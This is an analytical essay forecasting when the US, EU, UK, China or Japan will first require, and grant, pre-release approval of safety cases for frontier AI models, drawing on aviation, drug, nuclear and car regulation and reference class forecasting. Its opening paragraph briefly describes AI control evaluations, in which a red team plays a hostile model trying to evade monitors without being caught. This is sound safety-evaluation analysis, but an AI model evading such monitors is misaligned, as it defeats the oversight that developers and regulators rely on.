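In the control argument, the developer assumes the worst about the model's intentions and sets up monitors and limits on its access. A separate team then plays the part of a hostile model and tries to do damage without getting caught. If the team fails often enough, the developer has evidence of safety that doesn't depend on the model's intentions. This evidence holds only if the team is at least as good as the model at evading the safeguards, which gets harder to guarantee as models improve.

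Safety cases have a mixed history. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had missed the hazard. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, warns that people asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Copying the safety-case format should save a few years of committee work, but it doesn't supply evidence that an AI system is safe, as METR found with Anthropic's staff survey.

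With so few developers, a regulator could put inspectors inside every major American laboratory, as METR has begun to do at one. But the FDA had many applicants to learn from, while four companies with secret methods will set few public precedents. Cotra also argues that safety standards must eventually apply across the whole industry and internationally, so a regime for four American firms would be incomplete.

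AI may speed up the checking. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that developers build a mathematical model of the world, write an exact statement of what counts as safe, and have a verifier check a proof that the AI system complies. AI systems have become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check, so the proof step looks much more feasible than it did in 2024. Writing the exact statement is still the obstacle, as it was for the aircraft detector, and "does not help anyone cause a disaster" is harder to define than "helicopter". AI has helped more modestly with ordinary assessment work. METR, for example, used free access to Anthropic's models mostly for data analysis. However, developers are using the same tools to build the next model.

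### Use before approval

The closest precedent in the record is probably the use of cars with neural networks on American roads. Companies put the cars into use on their own judgement, states asked for paperwork, and regulators intervened after something went wrong, as California did with Cruise. Frontier AI has followed the same sequence, including the temporary removal of a product in June 2026. The public has been using advanced AI since at least November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so on this view the useful question is when an assurance regime will catch up with that use, not when regulators will accept the technology.

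Regulation can take decades to catch up with a technology. Ford began mass-producing cars for the American public in 1908, and Congress passed the first major federal vehicle safety law in 1966. Rules that arrive late also tend to be more lenient toward products already on sale. When Congress gave the FDA power over new medical devices in 1976, existing types could stay on the market while the agency reviewed them, which took decades for some of the riskiest. The EU has done something similar on a smaller scale by giving AI models released before August 2025 two extra years to comply.

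The comparison fails for two reasons. First, a regulator can recall a car after its first serious crash, and the harm is limited to the people in the crash. If the worst predictions about AI are right, there may be no chance to correct the first serious failure. Second, frontier developers use their strongest models internally before selling them. METR's November assessment was about the effect of AI on Anthropic's own research, and approval before sale would not cover that use. Regulators who only oversee products on the market could therefore catch up with those products and still miss some of the danger.

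### Proposals to license AI like a drug, an aircraft or a reactor

Some people want to reverse the order and require permission first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) discussed licences as one way to enforce safety standards on the most capable models.

Stein and Dunlop (2023), in *Safe before sale*, propose an approach based on the FDA's, in which regulators would examine the most powerful models at several points in development and after release, and the developer would have to prove safety each time. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, are more doubtful. Drug regulators approve a product with a fixed recipe and a stated purpose, using trials that reveal most of the harm. A frontier model is hard even to define as a product, because other companies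 adapt it and connect it to tools. Some of its risks are also of unknown kinds, and can affect people who never used it. Carpenter and Ezell don't reject the idea, but think regulators would first need better tests and some experience with lighter rules.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argue against licensing because the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling. A licence rule would therefore restrain a shrinking share of the people able to build one, while protecting the large companies that can afford to comply. This is a strong argument against relying on licences to keep a capability scarce for long, but a weaker one against licensing only the newest models, which few companies can afford to train. Even a year's control over those models could be worthwhile if the aim is to learn what a new capability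 does before it becomes cheap.

Aviation's most transferable practice may be publishing its accident investigations so that competitors can fix the same problems. METR did something like this in August 2026, when it reported on an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Cotra says the report gave readers enough evidence to reach their own view. But METR depends on companies for access, whereas air accident investigators have a legal right to examine the wreckage.

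*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) adapts a method from nuclear power. An analyst traces each path from a model's abilities to a disaster, estimates the chance of every step and combines the results. Reactor engineers can base many of their estimates on records of how often pumps and valves fail. For AI, the estimates are mostly expert guesses, and their errors multiply. If a path has five steps and each estimate is too low by a factor of three, the final figure is too low by a factor of 243. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore advises companies to use such estimates when setting limits on capabilities, but not to rely on them alone when deciding whether to release a model.

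## Make the forecast, and check it as events arrive

Reference class forecasting starts from how similar projects turned out and only then considers what is special about the new one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in 1979. They argued that people who plan from the details of their own project usually expect it to go better than comparable projects went. Kahneman's best-known example was a school textbook on decision-making that he and some colleagues expected to finish in about two years but that took them eight. During the project, he asked one of them how similar teams had fared, and the colleague recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years.

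Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large projects, turned the idea into a procedure. A planner picks a class of finished projects, works out how far each one overran, and raises the new estimate to match. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues) cites average cost overruns of 40% for rail projects and 157% for the Olympic Games. A railway budgeted at £1 billion should therefore start from an estimate of about £1.4 billion, before any adjustment for how it differs from past projects. The American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005, according to Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006), and Britain made it mandatory for estimating the cost of government transport projects.

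### How well the method works

Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles and found the results positive on the whole. Most of the tests apply the method to old projects whose final cost is known:

- For 420 public buildings in Turkey, it forecast costs more accurately than the conventional estimates.
- For 23 construction projects, it beat two standard techniques, one that extrapolates from progress so far and one that simulates many possible outcomes.
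- For 110 transport projects in Iceland, it offered no clear benefit, because the existing estimates were already good.
- For 57 dams financed by the World Bank, it would have stopped some bad projects, but also some worthwhile ones.

The main criticism of reference class forecasting is that the choice of class determines the forecast. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, tried four classes for one building job, from all construction down to the finishing of offices. The method outperformed the other methods only when the class closely resembled the job. In a study of 52 projects, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam found that matching on more characteristics made forecasts more accurate but also less reliable, because each class contained fewer projects.

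This problem is much worse for AI regulation, where the broadest class has four cases, most of them unfinished. Two refinements help a little. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer proposed giving more weight to the most similar cases. Bordley started with the class and added evidence about the case at hand, which reduced the error in simulated decisions. The forecast below uses both.

### Two questions that events can settle

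Question 1 is when a major jurisdiction will first require an approved safety case before a developer releases a frontier model. It settles on the first day when all of these hold:

- A binding law or rule is in force in the United States (at federal level), the European Union, the United Kingdom, China or Japan.
- It covers general-purpose models above a stated level of capability or training computation.
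- The developer must submit an argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of catastrophe is acceptable. The law need not call it a safety case.
- Release is illegal until a public authority, or an assessor it has authorised, approves the submission. A law that permits release when the reviewer misses a deadline does not count.

Question 2 is when the first model will pass such a review. The question resolves when the authority publicly confirms that it has approved a named model under that law. Models already on sale that the law exempts do not count.

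Current proposals are a useful test of the wording. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before the US Congress, MONITOR, SAFE and FRONTIER, which would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Anthropic has also sent Congress a draft, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assesses a plan from OpenAI.

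| Proposal or event | Would it settle Question 1? |
|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Probably, once in force, because a model would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Only if the regulator made approval a condition of release; a power to block is not enough |
| FRONTIER Act | No, because it sets no binding federal safety standards |
| Anthropic's draft | No; the government could block a model it found might kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but developers would not need permission |
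| OpenAI's plan | No; a government evaluation would be mandatory, but the evaluator could not stop the release |
| China's registration of AI services | No, because it mostly tests what a model will write |
| The June 2026 order against Anthropic | No, because it was a one-off use of national-security powers |

California is left out because a state law would answer a different question, though a licence there would affect most American developers.

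### From the record to probabilities

Question 1 most resembles milestone 5, the first final rule or guidance. The constant-rate formula uses the number of events and the years of waiting to estimate the chance of an event in any period. Applying it to each of the three classes gives three starting points for the forecast.

Across all four industries, regulators produced one such document in 24 industry-years of waiting.

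Aviation and rail alone had none in 9.9 industry-years. Regulators in those industries require the evidence before a system is used, and the worst failures kill many people at once.

The third class contains products that reached the public before anyone had to approve their safety, as frontier AI did. Scheduled passenger flights began in the United States in 1914, and Congress provided for federal certification of aircraft 12 years later, in 1926. Medicines had been on sale for centuries, so their wait is counted from the first federal drug law, in 1906, to the 1938 requirement to show that new drugs were safe, which is 32 years. American cars have been in mass production since 1908 and, after 118 years, still need no federal safety approval before sale. The class therefore has two events, the approval requirements for aircraft and medicines, in a combined 162 years.

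The third class is hand-picked, and a different analyst could pick other products. Including cars has the largest effect, lowering the estimated chance by the end of 2035 from 37% to 13%.

The three adjustments below are judgements. Each multiplies the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.

1. **Political pressure: multiply by 6.** Three serious bills are before Congress, Democrats take control of it in January, and any of five jurisdictions could settle the question. The multiplier would be larger if politicians had been more consistent. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported in late September that negotiations had stopped making progress, and the EU has been postponing rules.
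2. **A stricter requirement: multiply by 0.5.** In the four industries, guidance that an applicant may decline to follow was enough to meet milestone 5. Legislators find compulsory approval much harder to agree on. Illinois also has a frontier-AI law built on disclosure, like those of California and New York, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* adds that stricter state bills failed while modest ones became law. This adjustment does not apply to the third class, whose two events were already approval requirements.
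3. **Time to take effect: multiply by 0.5, for 2028 only.** Most of the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after passage. A law with that delay would have to pass by the end of June 2027 to be in force by the end of 2028.

For example, the four industries give a 21% chance by the end of 2030, or odds of 0.265. Multiplying by 6 and then by 0.5 gives odds of 0.795, or a 44% chance.

The table shows the chance from the record alone, followed by the adjusted one.

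| Class | Weight | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four industries | 40% | 12% → 17% | 21% → 44% | 38% → 65% |
| Aviation and rail | 20% | 9% → 13% | 16% → 36% | 28% → 54% |
| Use before approval | 40% | 3% → 9% | 6% → 28% | 13% → 47% |
| Weighted average | | 8% → 13% | 14% → 36% | 26% → 55% |

The weights are also judgements. Aviation and rail get less weight because they contain no events and the first class already includes them. The weights hardly matter, though, because equal weights would still give a 2035 average of 55%.

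The multiplier for political pressure matters far more. Halving it to 3 lowers the 2035 forecast from 55% to 39%, and doubling it to 12 raises the forecast to 71%. We can't tell from the record which value is right, because none of the four industries faced nearly this much political attention while waiting. The 2035 forecast is therefore better read as roughly even odds than as exactly 55%.

### When the first model would pass

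The forecast for Question 2 builds on the one for Question 1, because no system can pass a review until the review exists. It assumes that the first approval comes a year after the requirement takes effect. Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot ten months after Regulation 157 took effect, and the FDA took less than 14 months to review PAPNET. Frontier developers would probably apply immediately, since they would lose sales each month they waited.

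But a regulator may have a procedure and still not be satisfied, as PilotEye's five years without a certificate show. The forecast puts the chance of that at one in five. Both that figure and the one-year delay are judgements.

The same method gives a 30% chance that the requirement is in force by the end of 2029. Multiplying that by 0.8 gives a 24% chance that a model passes by the end of 2030. The chance is 42% by the end of 2035 and 3% by the end of 2028. The 2028 figure includes a second halving because a law would have to pass and take effect by the end of 2027.

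A forecaster could instead use the record of unchecked approvals. There were none in 18.3 industry-years where the regulator must have examined the learned part, which gives a probability of about 18% by the end of 2035. The forecast here is higher because it relies on political pressure and on developers being ready to apply. If safety cases for the most capable models prove as hard to judge as a level A component, even 18% will look too high.

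### What other forecasters expect

Published forecasts cover related events, mostly in the United States. In *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, 18 people gave a 10% chance that the federal government would have the power to veto frontier AI before 2028. The 13% for Question 1 by the end of 2028 looks high by comparison, because a veto is easier to enact than compulsory approval. The extra year, the four other jurisdictions and the new bills explain some of the gap, but the multiplier of 6 may also be too high.

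The probabilities are much higher on Manifold, where people bet play money. In April 2026, *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models* put the chance of a licence requirement by 2028 at 44%. *When will a national law be in force in the US* put the chance of a law requiring safety evaluations or licences at 64% before 2028. That market had four traders, and its prices are inconsistent. They were 69% for a law in force before 2029 but 66% for one before 2030, although any law that met the earlier deadline would also meet the later one. The market also put the chance of such a law before 2026 at 34%, and none came into force by then.

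Larger groups have been more sceptical, even when less was needed for a yes. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* covers only 2026, and in late July 2026 its 820 forecasters gave a 21% chance of a yes. A single new duty to report incidents would be enough under its definition, which Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* copies. An earlier question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation*, closed at 1% for a substantive federal AI law by the end of 2025, and Congress passed none. In 2023, forecasters in Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023) gave only a 10% chance that either would do so before 2026, and neither did.

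These sceptical forecasts were right, but being right over one or two years is weak evidence about the next nine, because a forecast of no change in a given year is usually correct even if change comes later.

### Observations that should change the estimate

The table starts from the 2030 figures of 36% for Question 1 and 24% for Question 2. Each multiplier is a judgement and applies to the odds.

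| Observation | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model causes an accident that kills hundreds of people | × 3, to 63% | × 2, to 39% |
| A congressional committee approves a bill that makes approval a condition of release | × 1.5, to 46% | × 1.5, to 32% |
| A standards body publishes a method, with pass criteria, for judging frontier safety cases | × 1.3, to 42% | × 1.5, to 32% |
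| An aviation regulator approves a learned component above level C | × 1.1, to 38% | × 1.2, to 27% |
| Neither house of Congress has voted on a frontier-AI bill by the end of 2027 | × 0.7, to 28% | × 0.7, to 18% |
| Congress passes a law that relies on disclosure and audits alone | × 0.5, to 22% | × 0.5, to 14% |

An accident has the largest effect on Question 1 because deaths have repeatedly moved Congress to act within a year or two. It has less effect on Question 2, since an authority created after a disaster would be slower to approve anything. The break-ins of 2026 led only to a voluntary accord, so incidents without deaths should count for much less.

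An approval above level C would matter mostly because it would show that a regulator had accepted something other than testing as proof that failures are very rare. The effect would be small because such a component would still perform only one task. Publication of the joint aviation standard, ED-324, should hardly change either figure, because its first issue covers nothing above level C.

Forecasters should not multiply these effects together when one event causes another. If a deadly accident leads a committee to approve a licensing bill within weeks, forecasters will already have largely accounted for the bill when they adjusted for the accident. The three bills now in Congress are part of the first adjustment, so forecasters should not count them again either.

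### Common mistakes

People who want to know when a regime will work often forecast whether a bill will pass. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that Congress passes a frontier-AI law by the end of 2028, and a 35% chance that such a law requires models to be approved. If it does, the requirement has an 80% chance of taking effect by the end of 2030, and if it takes effect, there is an 80% chance that a model is approved by that date. The chance of an approved model is then 0.6 × 0.35 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 13%. These inputs are only an illustration, but the probability falls quickly in any similar chain of conditions.

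Laws can also stay incomplete for years after they pass. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks, which four years later still had no settled definition of the "critical" incidents that companies must report. A year after California passed its frontier-AI law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, were still examining the choices the state had to make to implement it. And if an agency has too few evaluators to finish a mandatory evaluation by its deadline, developers can release their models unexamined.

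Even a first approval would not show that the regime works, because an authority might approve one model under heavy pressure and then take years to decide on the next. Routine approval (milestone 6) would be better evidence, but it may take a while to reach because there are so few frontier developers.

Another mistake is to assume that official dates will hold. If the SAFE AI Act passed in June 2027, most of it would officially start in December 2028. That date would be set in law, but legislators may postpone it, as the EU did, if the supporting standards and procedures run late. The rules would be usable in mid-2029 with a slippage ratio of 1.4, like that of EASA's guidance on Level 2 AI, or at the end of 2031 with a ratio of 3, like that of ED-324.

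It also helps to check what a deadline covers. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the White House published dates for the six companies in its voluntary accord. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. All six companies could therefore meet the December deadline before anyone has audited a model, so the odds on both questions should not change.
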